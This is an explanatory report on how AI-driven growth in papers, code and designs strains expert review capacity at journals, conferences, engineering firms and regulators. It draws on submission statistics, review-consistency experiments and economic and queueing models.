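# Human expert review when AI produces designs faster than specialists can check them

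## What does expert review do, and why is its capacity hard to expand?

In expert review, a qualified person checks a piece of work before other people rely on it. Scientists review papers before a journal prints them, licensed engineers review drawings before a contractor pours concrete, and government agencies review trial data before a company sells a drug. This arrangement has always depended on work taking long enough to produce that reviewers could roughly keep up.

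AI systems that write text, code and mathematics have upset that balance. A plausible paper used to take expertise, data and months of labour, and *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that these requirements worked as a crude filter on unreliable work. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce but not comparably easy to check. The same concern applies to computer code, building designs and applications to regulators. In each case, the strain falls on reviewer capacity, the amount of work that the available qualified people can check to a given standard in a given time.

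### Three gates

At a journal, an editor reads each manuscript and either rejects it at once or sends it to outside specialists, called referees, who comment and recommend an outcome before the editor decides. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimate that of every 100 submissions, editors reject 45 without review, reject 25 after review and accept 30, though they call these figures speculative. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' guidance, *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, an editor may ignore the referees' advice and is ultimately responsible for what the journal selects.

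When a journal accepts a paper, a few specialists have read it and an editor has found it worth printing, but usually nobody has repeated the experiment. Outsiders tend to think acceptance certifies more than that. Journals rarely pay referees, so universities cover the cost of reviewing through salaries. If the result is wrong, the authors answer for it and the journal can retract the paper, but the referees, who are often anonymous, seldom answer for it in public.

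Engineering sign-off, by contrast, puts a name on every drawing. In every US state, only licensed Professional Engineers may sign and seal engineering plans, according to NSPE, the engineers' national society. The seal certifies that one identifiable engineer accepts responsibility for the design. NSPE's *What is the PE Sign/Stamp Process?* describes that engineer as accountable to the licensing authorities for the work, and as having authority over public safety that overrides the company's. The client pays for the sign-off as part of the design fee.

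Software has a less strict form of expert review. A programmer proposes a change (a pull request), and a code owner, the person in charge of that part of the code, approves it before it goes in. Code owners generally don't need a licence, and their employer usually pays for the time they spend reviewing. If they approve a bad change, they may be embarrassed or, at worst, lose their job.

When a product needs regulatory approval, a public agency judges evidence that the applicant has gathered. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States runs the trials at its own expense and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose physicians, statisticians and chemists decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Applicants' fees cover a large part of the cost of review, and taxpayers cover the rest. The manufacturer can still be held liable for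 a harmful drug after the FDA approves it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient's claim against a manufacturer over warnings on a label that the FDA had approved.

### Four jobs in one decision

*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) lists three functions of a review: verification, gatekeeping and improvement (advice that makes the work better). Gatekeeping combines judging whether work matters with allocating something scarce, and these two tasks diverge under pressure. The list also omits responsibility, which is the main purpose of an engineer's sign-off. A single decision to approve or reject therefore involves at least four tasks, which are finding errors, judging importance, allocating places or permissions, and establishing who answers for the result.

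AI makes errors harder to find because fluent prose and tidy formatting are now weak evidence of careful work. It also introduces errors that referees seldom had to look for, such as invented references or code that doesn't do what the paper describes. But software can help more with finding errors than with any other part of review.

Ma separates the validity of a claim from its novelty and significance, and notes that a reviewer can often form a first view of the last two from an abstract, a figure and a sense of the field. Checking validity takes longer because the reviewer has to trace the reasoning through evidence, methods and assumptions. A surge in submissions therefore adds less work per paper for judging importance than for finding errors, though judging importance still requires someone who knows the field.

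Allocating limited places would get harder even if every machine-made submission were flawless. Suppose a conference has room for only 2,000 talks. When applications take almost no effort, more people apply for the same places, and organisers can no longer judge how serious applicants are by the effort they put in.

Taking responsibility for the work is the part of expert review that AI is least able to take over, because a licensing board cannot discipline a language model. Dougherty and Kiesler report that the computing society ACM recently changed its authorship policy to put more weight on authors' responsibility for being correct, while dropping the requirement to disclose AI help with writing. This keeps a person accountable but does not give that person more time for checking.

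### Checking is not always cheaper than making

Many people expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one, and sometimes it is far easier. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but a computer can test a proposed answer in a split second. Sudoku, an example from Wei in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is also easier to check than to solve. If all expert review were like this, large volumes of AI output would not be a problem, because reviewers could test a million candidates and keep the ones that pass.

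A flaw may sit in any line of a long mathematical proof written in ordinary prose, so a referee who has checked 90 pages out of 100 has not yet established the theorem. Length is also a poor guide to the work involved. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. The time needed also depends on who is checking, since a claim that takes an expert minutes may take a novice days.

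Ma suggests a reason why prose takes so much work to check. An author has something like a graph in mind, with claims, evidence, assumptions and the links between them. Writing flattens the graph into a line of text and drops some of the links. Each referee then has to rebuild the graph, so having three referees triples that work.

Reviewers cannot determine by reading alone whether a drug helps patients survive five years. That takes five years to observe, however quickly an AI system proposed the compound. The agency can review the trial report in months, but the applicant must first run the slow trial that produces it.

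Some things are easy to make but impossible to check in general. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike defends the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He grants that people would struggle to judge a whole codebase written by a machine, because subtle bugs could be anywhere. But if a second AI system points out a suspected bug, a person can judge that suspicion far more easily than they could have found the bug. This seems right, since a reviewer can test a specific claim, such as a mistake in line 212, locally. However, an approver would like to say that the code has no mistakes at all, and a list of suspected bugs, however good, does not establish that.

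In *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery by AI, each candidate takes *c* resources to generate and an average of *τ* to verify, so a budget *B* covers *B*/(*c* + *τ*) candidates if every one is checked. If a paper takes 200 hours to write and 18 to review (three referees at six hours each), cutting the writing to 2 hours yields about eleven times as many papers from the same total hours. Eliminating the remaining writing time adds only another 11%, because review already takes up nearly all the time. *NOVA* formally describes this as the regime in which verification throughput limits the rate of discovery.

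The example also assumes that the hours saved on writing can move across to reviewing. Mostly they can't.

### Why the supply of reviewers grows slowly

Expert reviewers take years to train. To use the seal, an American engineer needs a four-year accredited degree, two exams and four years of experience under a licensed engineer, so a student who starts today will be signing drawings in about eight years. NCEES (2026), the body behind the US engineering and surveying exams, counted 93,869 exams in 2024–25 and expected a record of more than 100,000 in 2025–26. That is a rise of about 7% in exams taken, which may differ from the rise in licensed engineers. Journals don't license reviewers, but their requirements can be similar. The Company of Biologists asks the paid referees in its pool for the journal *Biology Open* to have a doctorate and ideally five or more years of research after it.

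People with this training are not interchangeable. The Council of Science Editors' *Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities* tells reviewers without the right expertise to decline, since they risk recommending a deficient paper or rejecting a good one. ICMJE also expects reviewers with a conflict of interest to step aside, and in a narrow specialism the people best able to judge a paper are often the author's collaborators or rivals. Reviewers can't always use AI to save time, because they may not upload a manuscript to a tool that cannot assure confidentiality. In engineering, the limit is legal, because an unlicensed engineer may not sign off on a design, however skilled they are.

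Aczel and colleagues estimated that researchers wrote about 21.8 million journal reviews in 2020. At six hours each, a figure based on reviewers' own reports, that comes to about 130 million hours. The time given by reviewers in the United States alone was worth about $1.5 billion. Aczel and colleagues describe reviewing as a case of "cost disease", the economists' term for services that become more expensive relative to everything else because each unit still takes as much labour as ever. A string quartet, for example, still takes four players as long to perform as it did in 1800.

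Paying reviewers can speed up review. *Biology Open* contracted reviewers in advance and offered them £220 per manuscript if the report was good and on time. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that the average review time fell from more than seven weeks to just over five working days. The journal used the scheme only where its pool had suitable expertise, so the result does not cover the manuscripts that are hardest to place. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, found that payment modestly raised the share of invited reviewers who finished a report, and editors saw no difference in quality. Payment can get existing experts to review sooner or for a few more hours, but it does not quickly produce new experts.

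AI may also shrink the future supply of expert reviewers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "Missing Junior Loop". Because people become experts by doing routine work, a firm that automates that work stops training the people who would later check the AI's output. This result comes from an economic model and depends on juniors having no other way to learn, though the paper suggests they could practice on AI-generated exercises. Still, the eight-year path to an engineer's seal requires the kind of supervised junior work the paper describes.

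### Two kinds of mistake, and the base rate

A reviewer can accept unsound work (false acceptance) or reject sound work (false rejection). The damage from a given error rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of submitted work that is sound.

Suppose reviewers pass 90% of sound work and mistakenly pass 20% of unsound work. They receive 100 submissions, of which 60 are sound. AI output that takes little effort to produce then adds 200 more, all unsound. Assume the reviewers still have time to check every submission with the same care.

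| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 100 | 300 |
| Sound submissions (base rate) | 60 (60%) | 60 (20%) |
| Sound work accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Unsound work accepted | 8 | 48 |
| Share of accepted work that is sound | 87% | 53% |

Nearly half of what the reviewers approve is now unsound, even though they are exactly as good at reviewing as before. In general, if reviewers pass sound work at rate *r* and unsound work at rate *δ*, and the base rate of sound work is *b*, then the sound share of accepted work is *rb*/(*rb* + *δ*(1 − *b*)). The example is deliberately pessimistic. AI could also raise the base rate by helping careful authors catch their own mistakes, and which effect is larger has to be measured in each field.

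### Review was unreliable before AI

Real values of *r* and *δ* are hard to obtain because nobody knows for certain which papers deserved to be accepted. The next best option is to review the same papers twice. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done this on two occasions, well before AI-written papers were a concern.

In 2014 the conference's programme chairs sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports on the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). About half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer,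 Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 203 of them (23.0%). This time, 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of them.

If every paper had one right outcome, one committee was wrong each time the two disagreed, so at least 11.5% of decisions in 2021 were wrong. The error rate could be much higher, since both committees can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence stress that consistency does not imply correctness, since two committees that judged papers by counting references would agree perfectly.

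But it is doubtful that there is one right outcome when reviewers must also judge a paper's importance. The researchers' statistical model attributed about half the variation in scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, to opinions that other reviewers did not share. They also followed the papers for seven years and found that scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, but the researchers reasonably interpret this as evidence that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at picking out the best.

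In 2021 the two committees selected 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. By that reasoning, a venue that responds to a surge in submissions by accepting a smaller share of them makes its decisions more arbitrary.

The comparison between the two years also shows that review capacity can expand. Submissions rose more than fivefold between the experiments with no obvious change in consistency. The conference kept up by recruiting more reviewers, from 1,474 in 2014 to more than 8,000 in 2021, or roughly nine for every ten submissions in both years. Presumably it could do this because the extra papers came with extra authors, and someone who can write a machine-learning paper can usually be persuaded to review one. When the same people submit more papers each,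 the growth doesn't bring in new reviewers.

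## How far have submissions outrun reviewers at journals and conferences?

Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference recruited 20,518 reviewers, about 95 for every 100 papers, a slightly higher ratio than in 2014. Two other large AI conferences, ICLR and AAAI, also have nearly one reviewer per paper. ICLR (2026) counted 18,054 reviewers for 19,525 valid submissions. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people.

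| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviewers per 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 88 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 20,518 | 95 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 92 |
| AAAI 2026 | nearly 29,000 | 28,000 (whole committee) | about 97 |

By headcount, then, submissions have not outrun reviewers at these conferences. What has become scarcer is experience.

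### Conferences found people, but not always experts

If a committee triples in a year, at least two-thirds of its members did not serve on it the year before. Nobody can train 19,000 specialists in that time, though some of AAAI's new members may have reviewed elsewhere for years.

The NeurIPS chairs say that recruiting on a larger scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle a paper. In 2025 they had to take more area chairs (the people who oversee the reviewers of a group of papers) from self-nomination forms, so more of them were doing the job for the first time. Experience doesn't always help, because some topics are so new that the experts on them are only starting to form a community. The chairs also noticed what they interpreted as fatigue. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private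 discussion.

ICLR's reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 each. If each review took six hours, as researchers report for journals, each reviewer did roughly 25 hours of unpaid work, for a total of about 457,000 hours. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the papers, about a quarter, presumably many of them after reading discouraging reviews.

Submissions also grew at conferences other than the three in the table. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that submissions to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, rose 24% to 16,092 in 2026. FAccT (2026), a much smaller conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reported a 21.3% rise to 985.

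Organisers who invite proven reviewers get many refusals. To review its 2026 workshop proposals, NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of past years' top reviewers, and recruited 353 (35%).

### Journals send twice as many invitations

The scientific publisher Elsevier received about 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Submissions to its competitor Springer Nature grew by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) collects these figures from the publishers' reports and compares them with the growth in published papers, which was roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

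Some of the recent growth may come from rejected papers being submitted again. A manuscript that three journals reject and a fourth accepts counts as four submissions. On arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review and normally post each one only once, submissions grew by 14.3%, from 248,823 to 284,486. The comparison is rough because arXiv covers fewer fields than the publishers, but the number of distinct papers may well be growing more slowly than the publishers' submission totals.

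Submissions grew faster in early 2026. Journals using the manuscript system ScholarOne received 33% more submissions in the first quarter than a year earlier, compared with 17% growth the year before, according to *Is Growth Always Good News?* by Dahl, who manages ScholarOne at the technology company Silverchair. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had been getting fewer than 15 a quarter and 20% at those getting more than 1,500. Dahl worries most about the small journals, which often rely on part-time editors and volunteers.

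The 81% figure needs some care, though, because for a journal that received 14 manuscripts it means about 11 more. Journals chosen because they had few submissions one year will also tend to receive more the next, even if nothing has changed, because some of them were just having a quiet year.

Editors reject many of the additional submissions before any referee sees them. On ScholarOne, rejections without outside review rose 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions rose 43%. Editors issued 1.69 of these desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17%, so the journals that first received the extra manuscripts did not publish most of them.

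Finding referees for the rest has become harder. In Silverchair data that Achim cites, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. At those rates, an editor who needed three referees had to send about seven invitations in 2018 and about fourteen in 2024. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because a reader who looked at the previous year's report commented on Dahl's post that it was almost a third rather than a half.

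The supply of journal reviewers probably held steady or rose a little, while demand for them rose much faster. Researchers accepted review invitations at about half the earlier rate, but the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period.

The decline also began long before ChatGPT. Achim cites Fox and colleagues (2017), who studied six journals in ecology and evolution and found that the share of invitations leading to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. AI has added pressure to a system that was already struggling to recruit reviewers, and checking its output takes up some of the time it saves researchers. In a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

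### How much of the growth did AI cause?

NeurIPS submissions rose by about 33% a year between 2014 and 2020, before AI writing tools were common, and by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025, as those tools spread. If the earlier rate had continued, the 2025 conference would have received about 40,000 papers.

So NeurIPS has probably grown mostly because AI's success drew more people into the field, not because of AI writing tools. That would also explain why the number of reviewers has kept up.

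The doubling of AAAI's submissions in a single year is harder to attribute to new researchers, because people don't enter the field that fast. Its 2026 submissions had 75,000 different authors, about 2.6 per paper. Separating newcomers from established researchers who now write more would require comparing the number of papers per author across years.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the effect of AI itself by estimating how much more researchers wrote after adopting large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Achim's summary, manuscript output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the researcher's characteristics.

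An effect of that size could account for much of the growth at journals. If 40% of researchers adopt these tools and each then writes 50% more, total output rises by 20%, which is about what Elsevier reported for 2025. But each researcher adopts the tools only once. For submissions to keep growing by 20% every year, more researchers would have to start using AI each year, or those already using it would have to keep speeding up, which better models might make possible.

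The estimate also reflects more than the effect of AI, because researchers choose when to start using these tools. Someone with three half-finished manuscripts has more reason to start than someone with nothing to write, so some of the increase that followed would have happened anyway.

### One journal's records

Submissions to *Organization Science*, a leading management research journal, rose 42% after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. The journal's AI Task Force analysed 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, scoring each text from zero to one with Pangram, a commercial tool that detects AI writing. Cohen describes the findings in *AI is flooding peer review*.

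By February 2026, most papers showed some AI involvement, and papers with AI-writing scores above 70% were the fastest-growing group. Submissions with little or no AI writing declined after ChatGPT's release as AI-assisted ones climbed, so many of the AI-assisted papers probably replaced papers that the same people would once have written without AI. Counting every AI-assisted paper as an extra submission would therefore exaggerate AI's effect on volume.

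The team also tested whether career incentives played a part. Many business schools pay close attention to a University of Texas at Dallas ranking that counts publications in 24 journals. The schools that had responded most strongly to this ranking in the past increased their submissions after ChatGPT's release, and the growth was concentrated in papers with AI scores above 15%. The pattern was similar when the team left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

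It seems likely that AI, together with pressure to publish, produced submissions that would not otherwise exist. The growth clustered in the most ranking-conscious schools and in AI-assisted papers, which new people entering management research would not obviously explain alone. This pattern is better evidence than the overall 42%, but it comes from one journal in one field, and the number of extra submissions is still unclear.

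AI probably caused a substantial part of the recent acceleration in submissions across journals as a whole. Growth of 20–30% a year is too far above the historical rate for new researchers to explain easily. But Dahl, who has the most detailed submission data, says the data cannot separate AI-assisted papers from legitimate growth in research, so there is no firm basis for attributing the whole surge to AI.

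### Good prose is no longer a good sign

The extra papers at *Organization Science* were not better on average. By January 2026, submissions scored 1.28 standard deviations below their January 2021 level on Flesch Reading Ease, a readability score that falls as sentences and words get longer. Papers with higher AI scores tended to be harder to read (a correlation of −0.4) and had more jargon, but they also had less hedging and more specific detail.

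After ChatGPT's launch, editors invited authors to revise and resubmit 11.9% of papers with AI scores of up to 15%, but only 3.2% of those with scores of 70% or more. This doesn't show that AI made any given paper worse, because authors with weak ideas may rely on AI more, and editors may dislike its style.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated writing went with a better chance of publication among manuscripts that people wrote themselves, but a worse chance among AI-assisted ones. An editor who used sophisticated writing as a quick sign of careful work would therefore tend to rank the AI-assisted papers in the wrong order.

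Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives the articles she receives a "sheen" that makes them sound better even when the underlying argument is missing.

Weak papers take up reviewers' time even when their flaws are obvious. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a message to a computer science mailing list, Balzer (2026) describes several papers that she believes, without proof, came almost entirely from AI. They were well written and even included formal rules and proof sketches, but they made no sense as a whole. She saw this at once, yet still had to spend time making sure and justifying her verdict. She also fears that a hurried reviewer might let such a paper through.

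ICLR found invented references in many submissions, and checking for them also took a lot of human work, even though they are easier to check than flaws in reasoning. Its software flagged suspicious references but raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper.

So far, *Organization Science* seems to have kept heavily AI-generated papers out. Judging by their abstracts, its published articles remain overwhelmingly human-written. But as submissions rose 42%, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven, and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

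### Reviewers who hand the job to AI

During peer review for ICLR 2026, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his work. He asked for help on social media, and Pangram, whose detector *Organization Science* used, analysed all 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that Pangram classed 21% of the reviews, or about 16,000, as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

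Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from striking results. But it also ran the same test on more than 10,000 reviews from ICLR 2022, before chatbots were widely available. It classed none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited, a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than 100 of the ICLR 2026 reviews.

This is a good test, though not an independent one. Reviews from 2022 are also an easy case, because people had not yet picked up chatbots' phrasing. And the test doesn't measure how many AI-written reviews the detector misses, so the true share could be higher than 21%.

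It is less clear what a "fully AI-generated" label implies about a review's quality. One reviewer might read a paper closely, write rough notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into paragraphs. Another might upload the paper and paste in the output. The detector classifies reviews only by their wording, so it could give both the same label. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, and it did not want to punish those whose judgements were sound. It ran two detectors on every review and alerted area chairs when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated, leaving them to judge its quality.

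Overload is an obvious explanation for the AI-written reviews. Plagiarism Today reports that ICLR gave each reviewer five papers and two weeks to review them. The senior programme chair, Bharath Hariharan, acknowledged that this was a heavy load. The same people seem to have relied on AI much less for their own papers; only 9% of those papers had more than 50% AI content.

But overload can't fully explain why reviewers use AI. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews show detectable AI use, even though researchers can turn down a journal's invitation if they are too busy. Some reviewers probably use AI because it is easy and nobody stops them. Authors also have little reason to complain. Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR gave an average score of 4.4, compared with about 4.1 for fully human ones, so an author who reports an AI-generated review risks losing a good score.

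Reviews written largely by AI may add very little. Cohen reports that at *Organization Science*, human reviews correlated with editors' decisions but AI-heavy reviews did not. Gartenberg, one of the senior editors on the team, says editors read the AI reviews rather than spotting them and throwing them out, but the reviews still didn't inform the final recommendation. If the same were true of the fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR, the conference would have had about 3.1 useful reviews per paper rather than the 3.9 it counted.

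## What happens to a review system when work arrives faster than it can be checked?

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first answer. Suppose a review office receives λ papers a week on average and can check μ papers a week. If papers arrive at random and take random lengths of time to check, the average paper spends 1/(μ − λ) weeks in the system, from arrival to decision. For an office that can check 10 papers a week, the formula gives these results:

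| Papers arriving per week | Share of time the office is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of papers in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a week | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 12 | 100% | keeps rising | grows by 2 a week |

Going from 8 papers to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but makes the wait four times as long. The office cannot save its idle hours for a busy week. If it is busy 80% of the time, it soon clears a group of papers that arrive together, but at 99% it has almost no spare time and the same group takes months to clear.

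The formula assumes a single line, constant average rates, independent arrivals, no withdrawals, and checking times that are mostly short but occasionally very long (an exponential distribution). Peer review breaks most of these assumptions, since conference papers all arrive at one deadline and many reviewers work in parallel. The figures are also long-run averages, and an office that started with no backlog and received 9.9 papers a week would take years to build up a ten-week wait.

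The last row of the table needs hardly any assumptions. If 12 papers arrive each week and reviewers finish 10, 104 papers will be waiting after a year, and a paper that arrives then will wait more than ten weeks.

### Something has to give

A conference can't let a backlog grow, because it has to announce its programme by a fixed date. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available. If *V* rises, the conference has to spend less time on each paper, recruit reviewers it would not have chosen before, or change its acceptance rule, for example by rejecting more papers without review.

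Patent review gets measurably worse when examiners spend less time on each application. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Naito cites evidence that they then search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less valid on average.

The harm can also be hard to see from inside the review system. Suppose 30 of 100 submissions contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, or 24, and miss 6. Submissions then double, reviewers spend half as long on each, and the share of errors they catch also halves, to 40%. They still catch 24 errors but now miss 36. An editor who counts the errors that reviewers report would see no change. Naito notes more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while undetected errors rise with volume.

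### More weak papers through the same gate

Even if reviewers find the time to read everything as carefully as before, the work they accept becomes less reliable when a smaller share of submissions is sound. Suppose they accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of weak ones, and AI triples the number of weak papers from 70 to 210 while the number of sound ones stays at 30. The sound share of accepted papers then falls from 63% (24 of 38) to 36% (24 of 66).

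To get back to 63%, reviewers would have to accept only 14 of the 210 weak papers, which means cutting their false acceptance rate from 20% to under 7%. In general, if weak papers triple and sound ones don't increase, reviewers have to become a third as likely to accept a weak paper to keep that percentage from falling. They would also have 240 papers to review instead of 100.

The journal will also turn away sound papers if it has a fixed number of places. Say it has room for 38 papers, which was exactly enough before. Now 66 have passed review, and 24 of those are sound. If the journal has no other way to tell them apart, it will print about 14 of the sound ones.

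All of this depends on the extra papers being weak. If 30% of them were sound, like the original batch, the sound share of accepted papers would stay at 63% and the journal's only problem would be the number of papers to review.

### When effort stops sorting papers

Achim, whose figures on publishers' submissions appeared earlier, has built a model in which making papers easier to produce does damage even without a surge in submissions. The number of researchers is fixed and each has one project. The damage occurs because the editor can no longer learn as much from a submission.

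Researchers in the model know how good their own projects are, but the editor can see only a project's scope, which is roughly how much it attempts. A study with five experiments has more scope than a study with one. It could be worth more to science, but it takes more work to produce and longer to check. Before any papers arrive, the editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine submissions of each scope. Deeper review establishes more knowledge, and researchers want it because they value having their contribution confirmed.

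If the editor could see quality, the best policy would be to move reviewer hours to wherever one more hour would establish the most knowledge, until no further move helped.

The reviewer can't see how able each researcher is, so she uses the scope of their projects to sort them. She offers the more valuable review to broad projects and relies on the extra effort they take to keep weaker researchers from asking for it. Suppose this review is worth 5 units more to a weak researcher than the review they would otherwise get, but the effort of broadening the project outweighs that benefit, at 6 units. The weak researcher then submits a small project. If AI halves the extra effort to 3 units, the weak researcher submits a broad project too, as stronger researchers do.

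The editor can respond by demanding even more scope, but reviewers then have to check all of it. Achim proves that preserving any fixed gap between the two kinds of review eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget provides. The editor can instead make imitation less rewarding by giving strong projects less scrutiny than they deserve and weak ones more, which saves reviewer time but allocates it poorly. Once work is easy enough to produce, the same number of reviewer hours establishes less knowledge, or at best the same amount, even if the editor makes the best possible choices.

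Reviewers then make things worse by reviewing less. In the model, they are volunteers who offer more hours when the average hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge, and fewer when it establishes less. Suppose that the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours supplied, and that 10% more reviewer time would establish 5% more knowledge. An initial loss of 3% then leads reviewers to cut their hours by about 2%, which reduces the knowledge established by another 1%, for a total loss of 4%.

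The result reverses if the editor can observe quality. Weaker researchers then gain nothing by imitating stronger ones, so easier production only makes more projects worth undertaking. Verified knowledge and reviewer hours rise or stay level. The bottleneck in this model therefore comes from the editor's inability to see quality, and a journal could relieve it with better early evidence of quality, without recruiting more reviewers.

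Some evidence supports the model's main premise, that visible effort becomes less informative when work is easier to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues' finding about sophisticated writing, described earlier, fits this premise. Achim also cites Galdin and Silbert (2025), who found that generative AI made tailored job applications a weaker signal and left employers less able to identify stronger workers.

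Other parts of the model are less secure. Many authors would happily take a light review and a quick acceptance, but the model assumes they want deep scrutiny. It also assumes that AI does not reduce the effort of reviewing. The decline in what review establishes begins only past some level of technology, which Achim does not estimate, so we can't tell from the model whether journals have reached it. The decline stops if the editor gives up on sorting and treats everyone alike, because making papers even easier to produce then has no further effect. Under additional assumptions about which projects are efficient to check, it continues indefinitely.

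Even then, society could be better off. If verified knowledge falls from 100 units to 95 while the cost of producing research falls from 40 to 20, the net gain rises from 60 to 75, before counting reviewers' time. Achim studies how much knowledge peer review establishes and leaves open whether total welfare rises or falls.

### Careless review invites more papers

Authors also consider how good the reviewing is when they decide where to send their work. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025; published in *PLOS Biology* in 2026 as *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*) studies this choice by adapting a model of grant competitions. In the model, an elite journal has room for a fixed share of all manuscripts. Authors know roughly how good their papers are, and they submit if the chance of acceptance times the reward outweighs the burden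 of submitting.

If acceptance is worth five times the effort of submitting, an author will submit whenever the chance of acceptance is above 20%. If it is worth ten times the effort, the threshold falls to 10%. Authors therefore submit more papers when submitting takes less effort or when acceptance brings a bigger reward.

Less accurate reviewing also increases submissions. In an extreme case, suppose a journal can print 20 of every 100 manuscripts, and authors submit only if they have at least a 10% chance of acceptance. If authors and reviewers both judge quality perfectly, authors submit only the best 20 papers. If reviewers choose at random, every author has at least a 20% chance, so all 100 papers are submitted. The journal then has five times as many papers to review, and its reviews do nothing to select the better ones.

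This creates a feedback loop. More submissions force editors to ask more of their best reviewers or to use less suitable ones, so decisions become less accurate, and authors with weaker papers see a better chance of being accepted by luck. Authors also learn less from a rejection when reviews are noisy, so more of them send the same paper to another journal. And because journals share reviewers, a journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets the full benefit of the review while part of the burden falls on other journals.

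A loop like this can amplify a surge and then level off. If 10 extra papers lower review accuracy enough to attract 4 more, those 4 attract 1.6 more, and so on, the total settles at about 17 extra papers. Submissions keep growing only if each round attracts at least as many papers as the one before, and then they grow until every author submits everything. Bergstrom and Gross accept that this could happen in principle but think it unlikely under reasonable settings. They expect the loop to slow recovery from a temporary surge, because reviewing stays noisy for a while after the surge passes.

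The loop is not always bad for readers. In their model, noisier reviewing makes authors and reviewers worse off, but it can raise or lower the quality of published papers. In a numerical example, adding elite journals increased the reviewing load and also improved what the journals published.

The model probably understates the pressure from AI because it holds the number of manuscripts fixed. But it may also overstate that pressure, because one deterrent to submitting is the delay in publishing elsewhere, which a chatbot can't shorten.

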